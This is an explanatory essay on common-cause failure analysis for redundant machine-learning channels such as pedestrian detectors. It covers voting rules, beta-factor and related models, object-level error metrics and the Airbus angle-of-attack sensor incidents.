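# Common-cause failure analysis for redundant machine-learning channels

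## What a common-cause failure is and how it defeats redundancy

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more redundant parts of a system fail at once or within a short time. Common-cause failure analysis is the branch of reliability engineering that identifies such causes, estimates how often they occur and evaluates the measures against them. It developed in the nuclear power industry. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, traces the first guideline to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to the slides, virtually all functional-safety standards now require the analysis, whatever the industry.

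Engineers now have to analyse some redundant parts that are machine-learning models, such as two neural networks that both detect pedestrians so that one can catch what the other misses. Researchers were slow to apply the hardware methods to these models. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defence against common-cause failure.

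### Channels and voting

A channel is a complete path from input to output that can perform the safety function by itself. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, one channel consists of a camera, the software that finds people in its images, and the braking logic. A radar with its own processing and braking logic is another. A learned channel is one that includes a trained model. Redundancy means having more channels than the function needs.

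A system with several channels needs a rule for turning their outputs into one action. Engineers write such rules as MooN, read "M out of N", meaning that the system acts correctly as long as M of its N channels work. Under 1oo2, a car brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian, so it misses a pedestrian only when both channels do, but a false alarm from either channel also stops it. Under 2oo3, the system follows any two channels that agree, so it can tolerate one channel that misses a pedestrian or raises a false alarm. Doran (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, describes voting as failure masking. The outvoted channel has still failed, but its failure does not reach the output as long as the failed channels are in the minority.

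### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

A demand is an occasion on which the channels must give the right output. If each of two channels misses 1 demand in 100, and the misses are independent, both channels miss on 1/100 × 1/100 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Adding a second channel no better than the first has therefore cut the misses a hundredfold, and a third would bring them to 1 in a million. Few improvements to a single channel reduce misses this much, which is why designers so readily choose redundancy.

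Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both. Over 100,000 demands, each channel misses 1,000, including 100 that both miss because of the shared cause. The other 900 misses in each channel are independent and coincide by chance on about 8 demands. The pair therefore misses about 108 demands, or roughly 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if all misses were independent. Adding a third channel exposed to the same cause would eliminate nearly all of the 8 chance coincidences but none of the 100 shared misses.

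The 10% in this example is the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also makes the redundant channels fail.

Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a conference paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at the same one tenth of all failures. Common causes defeat redundancy because no number of extra units can push the system's failure probability below the probability of the common cause. They dominate because a highly redundant system rarely fails unless all its redundant units fail, usually from one shared event. In the example above, shared causes likewise account for a tenth of each channel's misses but for 100 of the 108 joint ones. Jones concludes that where common causes are significant and the failure probability is fairly low, using more than two or three identical units usually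 adds little reliability.

The one-tenth figure is a rule of thumb for engineered equipment, and there is no obvious reason to expect trained models to follow it. If half of the misses were shared instead of a tenth, the same two channels would both miss about 1 demand in 200, and the second channel would do little more than halve the misses of the first. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that neural networks' errors were too correlated to assume independence.

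### Root cause, coupling factor and defence

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that common-cause failure still has no agreed definition after almost five decades of work. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, counts an event only if separate channels fail concurrently and the system fails as a result. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, which pools plant data from several countries, also includes events in which two or more components are only impaired, provided that the impairment lasts over a relevant interval and results directly from a shared cause. Both definitions require a shared cause, so two channels that miss the same pedestrian for unrelated reasons have failed by coincidence and do not count. The usual definitions also exclude cascades, in which the failure of one channel causes the next to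 fail.

Analysts split the shared cause into a root cause, which is why a channel fails, and a coupling factor, which lets the same cause affect the other channels. The coupling factor can be a shared design, location, maintenance staff or software.

Airbus A320-family airliners carry three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. The flight computers use their readings to determine how close the wing is to a stall. In November 2008, an A320 on a check flight crashed into the sea off Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly. Water entered at least two of the three sensors, froze at altitude and locked the vanes in place. When the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to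 check its stall protection, the protection never triggered. The investigators also cited the crew's lack of training for such flights. The root cause of the sensor failures was water inside the sensor bodies, and the coupling factor was a single rinse that reached several sensors of the same construction. The maintenance manual already included a defence against this, covering the gaps with adhesive tape.

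Six years later, an A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three sensors froze within about a minute of each other, at nearly the same angle. According to BFU (2015), the German accident investigators' interim report, the flight computers interpreted the stuck readings as an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The crew regained control and nobody was hurt. The computers also compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that deviates too far. Because the two frozen sensors gave similar readings, the computers rejected the third, which had not frozen. This kind of comparison protects well against one bad channel, but it rejects the good channel when the other two fail alike.

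BFU watched the manufacturer examine all three sensors and reported no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. The root cause was still unknown, but the coupling was clear enough, since the sensors shared a part number and were exposed to the same cold, wet air. EASA could act on that coupling, and its *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) requires operators to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with another maker's model, designed to perform better in heavy rain. Operators may keep one sensor of the older type in the standby position.

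A defence is any measure that makes common-cause failures less frequent, by acting on either the root cause or the coupling factor. Using a sensor that works better in rain addresses the root cause. Using sensors from two makers, or putting distance or a barrier between channels, addresses the coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen note that root-cause measures also reduce independent failures. Breaking a coupling, however, can help even when nobody knows why the channels fail, which is often the case with trained models.

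### How a learned channel is made

Two neural-network channels can share any step of their development and deployment. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and it learns to recognize pedestrians from labeled examples rather than written rules. Developers first collect data, such as video from test cars, and annotators label it by drawing a box around each person. The developers usually start with a pretrained backbone, a large network already trained on general images, and build the specific task on top of it. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. After testing, a compiler converts the network into a form that runs fast on the car's chip, often by storing the weights at lower precision. Finally, the developers deploy the network behind a sensor, usually with the weights fixed from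 then on.

| Step | What two channels may share | A fault that could then reach both |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Recordings from the same cars, cities or seasons | A kind of road user that the recordings lack |
| Labelling | Annotators, vendor or written instructions | A whole group of objects with the wrong label |
| Pretrained backbone | The same downloaded network | A blind spot older than either project |
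| Training | Code, settings or the measure of error | A bug in the preparation of images |
| Compilation | Compiler, number format or runtime library | Wrong results for certain inputs |
| Deployment | Sensor, processor or surroundings | Fog, glare or a dirty lens |

In one respect, duplication helps learned channels less than it helps hardware. Two pumps of the same design wear at different rates, so a plain duplicate is useful. Zhang and Li observe that a network with fixed weights behaves deterministically. If it misses a pedestrian in an image, a second copy given the same image will miss the same pedestrian. An exact copy on the same input therefore protects against a failed processor but not against errors of learning. Any independence between two channels' learning errors must come from differences in how developers made the channels or in the inputs they receive.

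Such differences are hard to arrange. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that engineers generally use machine learning for functions that no other technique performs as well, so the obvious dissimilar channel, one without machine learning, is often unavailable. It adds that the independence of redundant learned components is hard to demonstrate even when they differ.

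Two teams might build pedestrian detectors with different network designs but train them on the same labelled images. If the annotators, hurrying or following a vague instruction, left people crouching at the kerb without a box, both networks would learn to treat a crouching figure as background. Both detectors would then miss a child who crouches to pick up a ball. The root cause is the labelling mistake, and the coupling factor is the shared set of labels. Correcting the labels would address the root cause, and having a second group label one team's images under its own instructions would weaken the coupling. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes the same chain in general terms, tracing a failure back to an insufficiency in the trained model, and that insufficiency to limitations in the training data or the model's architecture.

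The detectors differ from the A321's frozen sensors in when the fault arises. All three sensors worked at take-off, and two later froze. The detectors have their fault from the day they are trained, but it stays hidden until a demand triggers it. Ordinary testing may not expose it either, because if the test images have the same faulty labels, the test counts ignoring a crouching child as correct.

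Adding more networks does not help either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proves that when errors come from a gap in the training sample, such as a missing subpopulation, learning cannot in general make the models' errors independent. Running many models then gives false security on hard inputs unless their data are independent. The paper also finds that two weaker models, trained on independent halves of a dataset, often fail together less than two copies of one model trained on all of it. A team focused on the accuracy of each channel would probably reject this split, even though it improves the pair. Splitting the dataset would not help the two pedestrian detectors, though, because both halves would contain the same labelling mistake.

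Models can also share a source of failure after training, through what they read while running. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when AI agents vote on an answer, variety among them does not prevent joint failure if they all work from the same faulty evidence.

### One system or the whole fleet

A joint failure defeats several channels of one system on one demand. A fault in every deployed copy of a product gives many systems the same weakness, but each may fail on a different day. Nuclear practice distinguishes the two, and OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) classifies "fleet" events, the same or similar events at multiple sites, separately. The Airbus case involved both problems. Two sensors froze together on one aircraft, and when the American authorities issued their own directive, it covered 959 airplanes on the US register (Federal Register, 2017), most of which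 had presumably never had a sensor freeze.

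## Defining the channels, the demand and the joint failure

Before counting joint failures, an analyst has to decide where each channel begins and ends, which occasions count as demands and which outputs count as failures. These choices can make two channels appear to fail together when they do not, or hide joint failures that do occur.

### Where a channel begins and ends

Two pedestrian detectors that read the same camera are redundant only downstream of it, even if a diagram shows them as two channels. If mud blinds the camera on 1 demand in 1,000, the pair will miss at least 1 pedestrian in 1,000, however good the networks are. The analysis should therefore treat the camera as a single element on which both networks depend.

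Counting sensors leads to the opposite mistake. A fusion network reads camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data together and produces one list of objects. It has three inputs but only one path to the brakes, so a single training error can make it miss a pedestrian whom all three sensors registered. Gottschalk and colleagues list six ways to arrange sensors and networks:

| Arrangement | What it duplicates |
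|---|---|
| One sensor, one network | Nothing |
| One sensor, several networks | The networks, but not the sensor |
| All sensors, one fusion network | The sensors, but not the path |
| All sensors, several fusion networks | The networks, though each reads every sensor |
| One network per sensor, results combined afterwards | Sensor and network, up to the combining step |
| Several networks per sensor, results combined afterwards | The same, with extra networks behind each sensor |

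Engineers can only test the single fusion network as a whole, as with the single-sensor network, because it has no separate subsystems to test one by one.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, suggests judging a path by whether the car could drive safely on it alone. In Weast's preferred design, a camera-only subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem each meet this criterion. Giving each sensor its own network is not enough if the combining step waits for a second sensor to confirm every pedestrian, because then no path can brake by itself. Weast also squares one subsystem's failure probability to get the pair's. This assumes that the subsystems fail independently, which separate sensors do not ensure, since both subsystems might have learned from the same faulty labels.

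Redundant channels usually feed into a shared component before the system acts on their outputs. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a detector for driverless freight trains in which one channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, but both send their results to one voter, so the analysis has to include the voter's faults separately.

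Where a channel ends also determines what counts as its failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) studies an aircraft braking aid that looks for no-entry signs during taxiing. A network examines each image, and a later step confirms a sign after enough detections. An earlier study had put the confirmation step in the brake controller, but Pai counts it as part of the learned component. The component therefore fails when it does not confirm a sign, and missing the sign in one image is no longer a failure.

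### What counts as a failure

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) defines a safety barrier's probability of failure on demand as the probability that it fails when needed. The paper adds that a barrier can also act too late. A detector that finds a pedestrian too late for the car to stop has failed, even if the test log records a detection.

A pedestrian-detection function faces a demand only when a pedestrian is present. Counting empty road as a demand understates the failure rate and overstates the dependence between channels. Suppose two channels each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 10 of those misses are joint. If the channels failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 1, so the observed number is 10 times higher. Counting another 90,000 occasions with no pedestrian as demands lowers the expected number to 0.1, which makes the same 10 joint misses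 appear 100 times higher than expected.

The failure rate per hour is the failure probability per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands a day and a miss probability of 0.0016 for one two-channel module. With three independent modules, any of which can stop the train, they calculate 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, far below their limit of 10⁻⁷. This margin depends almost entirely on the modules failing independently. If the other two modules also missed more than about 1 in 1,300 of the demands that one module misses, the system would exceed the limit.

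Misses and false alarms should be counted separately. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, sort errors by whether they understate or overstate the danger, so a car placed too far away is grouped with the misses and one placed too close with the false alarms. If one channel misses a pedestrian while the other detects the pedestrian and also a phantom car, both outputs are wrong, but a vehicle that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle will still brake.

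Not every miss matters for the hazard. Oboril and colleagues count an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, and Weast would ignore a missed object 50 metres off the road. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimate how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. If two detectors shared most of their misses of distant parked cars but few of their misses of people in the road, a correlation over all errors would mostly describe the parked cars.

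Filters that separate critical misses from harmless ones also make mistakes. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that Kaul and colleagues flagged as critical were off the vehicle's path, because their collision check did not account for lanes. Gottschalk and colleagues refuse to discount any frames as harmless, since fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that people would have considered uncritical. It seems safest to report joint failures both before and after filtering, with the same filter for every channel.

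### Frames, objects and encounters

A camera delivers 20 to 30 images a second, so one pedestrian can appear in hundreds of them. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle ahead that a detector failed to match for about 16 seconds, in a dataset with ten labelled frames a second. That is about 160 failures if counted by frame, but one if counted by object or by encounter. Object and encounter counts differ when several people cross together, because five people are five objects but may require only one braking manoeuvre.

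Consecutive images are not independent demands. At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, a car moves less than half a metre between images, so a network will usually repeat its answer. Gottschalk and colleagues make the admittedly ad hoc assumption that correlation is high within a metre of travel and mostly gone after ten, so about 20 successive images count as one independent demand. In *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) warned that successive runs of looping software are often not independent, and that repeated failures may together end a mission even if none would do so alone.

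Pai's braking aid shows how much dependence between misses can matter. The aid confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, and it may fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses 1 image in 10 and the misses are independent, it misses seven or more images in about 1 operation in 20,000, which meets the target. If the network instead detects a given sign in either all 12 images or none, with the same miss rate per image, the system fails in 1 operation in 10. Test results for single images therefore cannot establish that the system meets its target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify them.

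Crashes caused by missed detections usually follow several misses in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracking software loses the car after 9 consecutive missed detections and 5 more lead to a collision. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection frequency, which stopped mattering above about 75%. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines failure using a "hazardous misperception pattern", which pairs a driving scenario, such as waiting to turn left, with the sequences of misperceived frames that would cause a crash in it.

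Counting errors by frame can therefore hide a joint failure. Suppose two channels each apply Pai's rule to the same 12 images. Channel A misses images 1 to 7, and channel B misses images 6 to 12. Only two misses coincide, fewer than the four expected by chance, so the frame-by-frame error correlation is negative. But each channel detects the sign in only five images, so neither confirms it and the aircraft gets no warning. If the system had pooled the detections before confirming, it would have had ten out of 12. Conversely, two channels that both miss the same three images of every sign would share many frame errors but never fail an encounter.

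For a safety claim, the encounter is the natural demand, and frame counts are kept for diagnosis. Counting encounters instead of frames makes the sample much smaller and the confidence bounds correspondingly wider.

### How the voting rule changes which coincidences matter

As an example, three independent channels could each miss 1% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm in 1% of the cases that call for no alarm.

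| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel may trigger (1oo3) | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 100 |
| Two must agree (2oo3) | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| All must agree (3oo3) | About 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under 1oo3, a miss is dangerous only if all three channels make it. Under 2oo3, a miss by any two channels is dangerous, and each of the three possible pairs has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 of missing together. False alarms are less likely under 2oo3, because two channels must raise one together, while under 1oo3 any single channel can.

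The notation needs checking in every source. Gleirscher and colleagues call their two-channel module 2oo2 because it needs two consistent results to report a clear track. It reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so it misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it, as with the 1oo2 rule for the braking car.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that if the failures of two components are positively correlated, assuming independence overestimates the chance that at least one fails and underestimates the chance that both do. When either channel can trigger on its own, assuming independence therefore overestimates the rate of false alarms and underestimates the rate of misses.

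Shared causes can also change which rule is better. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. Misses under 1oo3 rise a thousandfold, to about 1 in 1,000, while misses under 2oo3 rise only about fourfold, to 1.2 in 1,000. The rules now miss almost equally often, but 1oo3 still has a hundred times as many false alarms if those remain independent. A designer who chose 1oo3 based on figures that assumed independence would be accepting much more needless braking for only slightly fewer misses.

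### Scoring detectors object by object

When an image contains several people, the analyst has to decide what counts as one failure. Scoring by image marks a detector wrong if it makes any error in the image. If one detector misses only a pedestrian and the other misses only a cyclist, this method records a coincident failure, even though together the detectors found everyone. It can also undercount coincident failures, because an image in which both detectors miss the same five people counts no more than one in which both miss a single person.

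Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures that count objects instead. ("N-version" means that a system compares the results of several models or several inputs.) For an image $x$, let $E_i(x)$ be the errors of detector $i$, both missed objects and phantoms, and let $O(x)$ contain all the real objects and all the phantoms that any detector reported. Over a set of images $S$,

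$$Cov\_OD = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad Cer\_OD = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}.$$

Coverage (Cov_OD) falls only when all detectors make the same error, while certainty (Cer_OD) falls when any detector makes one. In Nagao and Machida's example, two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. The image-level versions of both measures are zero because neither detector detected all three objects. Per object, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

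Two experiments tested the measures in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of five cameras mounted up to 0.6 metres either side of a car's centre line. One ran a single network, YOLOv8n, on images from up to five cameras, and the other ran up to five different networks on images from the centre camera.

| System | Images that no detector got fully right | Errors common to all detectors (1 − Cov_OD) | Cer_OD |
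|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 31.1% | 19.4% | 0.806 |
| One network, five cameras | 25.8% | 9.7% | 0.687 |
| Five networks, one camera | 22.9% | 4.4% | 0.628 |

The five networks still seem to fail together on nearly a quarter of the images when scored by image, but they share errors on an average of 4.4% of the objects in each image.

The networks' errors are still not independent. For YOLOv8n and a second network, RT-DETR, the published figures imply an average error rate of about 18.5% per network. Independent errors at that rate would coincide on about 3.4% of objects, but the two networks shared errors on 9.6%. Nagao and Machida also compared all 21 pairs from seven networks and found that dissimilar designs generally shared fewer errors, while members of the YOLO family shared more. One exception was YOLOv5n and SSD, which have different designs but had the lowest coverage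 of any pair, 0.842, perhaps because SSD was a weak detector.

Cov_OD is an upper limit that a real vote may not reach. It gives credit both for a pedestrian whom only one detector found and for a phantom that only one detector reported, because a good vote could keep the first and discard the second. A simple vote count treats the two alike. With five cameras, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but when the system accepted every camera's detections, its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.522 to 0.387. Cov_OD also gives each image equal weight, so a shared miss of a lone pedestrian lowers the score twenty times as much as the same miss among twenty objects. Neither measure accounts for whether the object was in the car's path.

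Object-level scores still depend on how the evaluator matches detections to real objects. Nagao and Machida required a minimum overlap between boxes and scored every camera against objects as the centre camera saw them, so some of the side cameras' errors may be displaced boxes rather than missed objects. Kaul and colleagues matched detections within 2 metres, and note that a detection 2.1 metres off counts as a miss even though a real planner might cope with it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a large position error can count as both a miss and a false alarm. If two channels both place a pedestrian 2.1 metres too far to the left, the score may show a joint miss and a joint false alarm even though the car would have braked anyway. Repeating the count with a looser and a tighter limit shows how many of the joint errors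 depend on the matching rule.

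## The beta factor and other common-cause models

Engineers can include some shared causes, such as a camera that feeds two networks, as separate elements in the system model. Rausand calls this explicit modelling in the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*. It suits causes that engineers have identified and can quantify. They cover the remaining shared causes implicitly, with one or a few parameters for how often channels fail together. The beta factor is the simplest and most widely used of these parameters.

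### The beta-factor model

Let λ be a channel's failure rate, for example in failures per million hours. The model splits it into a part that affects only this channel and a part that affects every channel in the group at once:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda.$$

However many channels the system has, a shared cause makes them all fail together at the rate βλ. For learned channels it is more natural to work per demand, with p as the probability that a channel fails on a demand. Two channels can then fail together through the shared cause, with probability βp, or through separate failures that happen to coincide:

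$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2.$$

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or the 108 joint misses per 100,000 demands calculated earlier. For channels that miss 1% of demands, a beta of only 1% is enough to double the joint misses compared with independent channels, and the more reliable the channels, the smaller the beta needed to double them.

Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces the beta-factor model to the nuclear power industry in 1974 and counts 20 variants published since. The model spread because it needs only one parameter beyond the failure rate, and it is still the default in IEC 61508. Engineers without failure data usually set that parameter by scoring the system's defences on a checklist. According to Govardhan Rao, a 2024 update to part of the standard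 left the beta method unchanged and added no defences specific to artificial intelligence.

Applying beta to trained models also goes beyond its use in IEC 61508. *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that the standard requires engineers to quantify random hardware failures, such as those from ageing, but to control systematic failures, including software faults, through procedures. A network that misses crouching pedestrians because of faulty labels has a systematic fault. SINTEF considers it a deficiency to leave systematic failures out of the calculation, because the predicted reliability may then differ from what operators experience.

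Even for hardware, the usual beta values may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed betas of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, two to four times the handbook values of 5% to 7%.

Beta is also a poor measure of progress. Rausand points out that the model holds the total failure rate fixed, so lowering β raises the independent part. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, a tenth of those misses are shared, and a team corrects the labels responsible for the shared ones. Each detector should now miss 0.9%. An analyst who sets β to zero but leaves p at 1% counts the corrected misses as independent ones. To avoid this, the analyst can measure p again after every change, or use what Rausand calls the C-factor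 model, which defines the common rate as a fraction of the independent rate.

The opposite can happen when a team improves each channel separately. If better training halves each detector's misses to 0.5% by removing only independent ones, β doubles to 0.2, even though the rate of shared misses, βp, stays the same and joint misses fall slightly, from 108 to about 102 per 100,000. Someone looking only at β could wrongly conclude that the pair had become worse.

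### Groups of three or more channels

In the beta-factor model, a failure affects either one channel or all of them, so a shared cause can never disable exactly two of three channels. SINTEF notes that 1oo2, 1oo3 and 2oo3 systems therefore all get the same common-cause failure rate, which it calls "rather unrealistic".

Field records contain partial failures. Among 346 level transmitters, Hauge and colleagues found three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. One established estimator, which counts every transmitter that failed in an event, gave a beta of 0.24 from these records. Another, which treats each event as a double failure, gave 0.13.

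#### The PDS correction

The Norwegian PDS method corrects the common-cause rate for the voting rule. Its name is a Norwegian acronym for "reliability of computer-based safety systems", and it has its main use in the oil and gas industry, according to Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*. The rate at which shared causes defeat an MooN system becomes

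$$\lambda_{MooN} = C_{MooN}\,\beta\lambda.$$

Beta has a slightly different meaning here. It is the probability that another particular channel fails from the same cause, given that one channel has failed. With two channels this is the ordinary beta factor. SINTEF's railway report lists these correction factors:

| Voting rule | 1oo2 | 1oo3 | 2oo3 | 1oo4 | 2oo4 | 3oo4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
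| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The factor of 0.3 for 1oo3 means that when a shared cause makes two particular channels fail, the third also fails 30% of the time. Each of the three pairs fails at the rate βλ, but adding up the pairs counts every triple failure three times. The analyst therefore subtracts the triple-failure rate, 0.3βλ, twice, which gives the 2oo3 factor of 3 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.4. The 2010 edition of the PDS handbook updated the common-cause model, so a hardware analyst should take the factors from a current edition.

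Learned channels can use the method's formula but need different values. A third network trained on the same faulty labels as the other two would probably share their misses, so the 0.3 would be closer to 1. If the third channel were a radar with separately labelled data, the value could be near zero.

#### The alpha-factor model

The alpha-factor model classifies failure events by how many channels fail. Its parameter α_k is the fraction of events in which exactly k channels fail. Suppose testers run three channels on the same demands and find 100 demands with at least one miss. Exactly one channel misses on 90 of them, two on 7 and all three on 3, so α₁ = 0.90, α₂ = 0.07 and α₃ = 0.03.

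For m channels tested at the same time, Rausand gives the probability that a particular set of k channels fails together as

$$Q_k = \frac{m}{\binom{m}{k}}\cdot\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_t}\,Q_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{k=1}^{m} k\,\alpha_k,$$

where Q_t is the total failure probability of one channel and α_t is the average number of channels that fail in an event, here 1.13. If each channel misses 1% of demands, all three miss together on about 8 in 10,000 and each pair misses without the third on about 6 in 10,000. A 2oo3 system therefore fails on about 27 in 10,000.

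Alphas and betas are easy to confuse. In this example, 10% of the events involve more than one channel, but those events contain 23 of the 113 individual misses, which gives a beta factor of about 20%. An analyst who used 10% instead would underestimate the dependence by half. The counts also include chance coincidences, about one of the ten multi-channel events, whereas the model's parameters are meant only for failures with a shared cause.

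The alpha factors describe partial failures well but treat every pair of channels alike. If two of the three channels share a backbone, most of the seven double misses may come from that pair. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines an extension that includes failure causes in the parameters. A similar extension might suit learned channels if analysts could sort enough joint misses by cause.

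#### The binomial failure rate model

The binomial failure rate model allows a shared cause to make only some of the channels fail. Shocks arrive at some rate, and each working channel then fails with probability r, independently of the others. Channels can also fail on their own between shocks. If r is 1, every shock makes all the channels fail, and the model reduces to the beta factor model.

For a learned channel, the equivalent of a shock is a difficult input, such as a pedestrian in fog, that any channel may miss but none is certain to miss. This shock model describes the effects of weather more plausibly than the all-or-nothing beta factor does. It fits a labelling fault less well, because such a fault may leave every network with the same blind spot.

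#### Models that agree on every pair

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, set several failure models to the same pairwise beta, the fraction of a component's failures in which a given other component also fails. With 30 components and a pairwise beta of 20%, the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.24 under lethal shocks to 6.0 under binomial shocks. At 5%, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.91. In their binomial model, every failure came from a shock, and at a pairwise beta of 20% each shock disabled a fifth of the components on average.

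Three channels are enough to produce a large difference. Suppose that each misses 1,000 of 100,000 demands and that every pair shares 100 of those misses. Leaving aside chance coincidences between independent misses, the models predict:

| Model | All three miss (1oo3 fails) | At least two miss (2oo3 fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 100 | 100 |
| PDS, with the factors above | 30 | 240 |
| Binomial shocks only | 10 | 280 |

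The beta-factor model is the most pessimistic of the three models for a 1oo3 system and the most optimistic for a 2oo3 system. Testers cannot tell which model is right by comparing the channels two at a time, because all three models agree on every pair. They need to count the demands that all three channels miss.

### Channels that belong to several groups

Each of these models applies to a common-cause component group, a set of components that share a coupling factor and so may fail from the same cause. Choosing these groups takes judgement even in nuclear plants, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory have discussed a need for revised guidance. Grouping learned channels is harder because their shared causes overlap. For example, three detectors may share training labels while only two of them share a backbone.

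Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, faced the same problem with redundant control software in nuclear plants. If two components belong to two groups, conventional models can give two different probabilities for the same joint failure, or count it twice. Putting all the components into the largest reasonable group avoids this but ignores their differences.

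Their solution uses a modified beta-factor model that Kančev and Čepin proposed in 2012. Each group w gets its own β_w, and a shared cause within a group always defeats the whole group. A component's total failure probability Q_t then splits into a dependent part Q_D and an independent part Q_I:

$$Q_D = Q_t\sum_w \beta_w, \qquad Q_I = \Bigl(1-\sum_w \beta_w\Bigr)Q_t.$$

A failure of only two out of three components needs a group of its own, so the analyst cannot count it twice.

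In an example with invented values, channels A, B and C each miss 1% of pedestrians. All three share labels, with a beta of 0.05, and A and B also share a backbone, with a beta of 0.2.

- The shared labels make all three miss on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands.
- The shared backbone makes A and B miss on 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 of demands.
- The independent misses are 0.75% of demands for A and for B, and 0.95% for C.

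All three miss if the labels defeat them, if C happens to miss when the backbone defeats A and B, or if three independent misses coincide:

$$0.0005 + 0.002 \times 0.0095 + 0.0075^2 \times 0.0095 \approx 0.00052.$$

This is about 5 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the labels, even though their beta is only a quarter of the backbone's. Under 2oo3 voting the backbone matters more, because losing A and B is enough to defeat the system. The next table shows misses per 10,000 demands if the team removes either coupling and each channel still misses 1%.

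| Design | All three miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared labels, A and B share a backbone | 5.2 | 27 |
| Shared labels, separate backbones | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Separate labels, A and B share a backbone | 0.2 | 22 |
| Fully independent | 0.01 | 3.0 |

A team using 1oo3 voting should spend its money on separate labels, while a team using 2oo3 voting should spend it on a separate backbone. A single beta for the whole group would not show this difference. With β = 0.25, the total for A and B, the model would predict 25 triple misses per 10,000 demands, about five times too many. With β = 0.05, it would predict only 7.7 double or triple misses instead of 27.

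Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It requires every component to have the same total failure probability. If C missed 3% of pedestrians while A and B missed 1%, a label beta of 0.05 would give either 5 or 15 shared misses per 10,000, depending on whose miss rate the analyst used. The betas can also add up to more than 1, and the analyst then has to scale them down.

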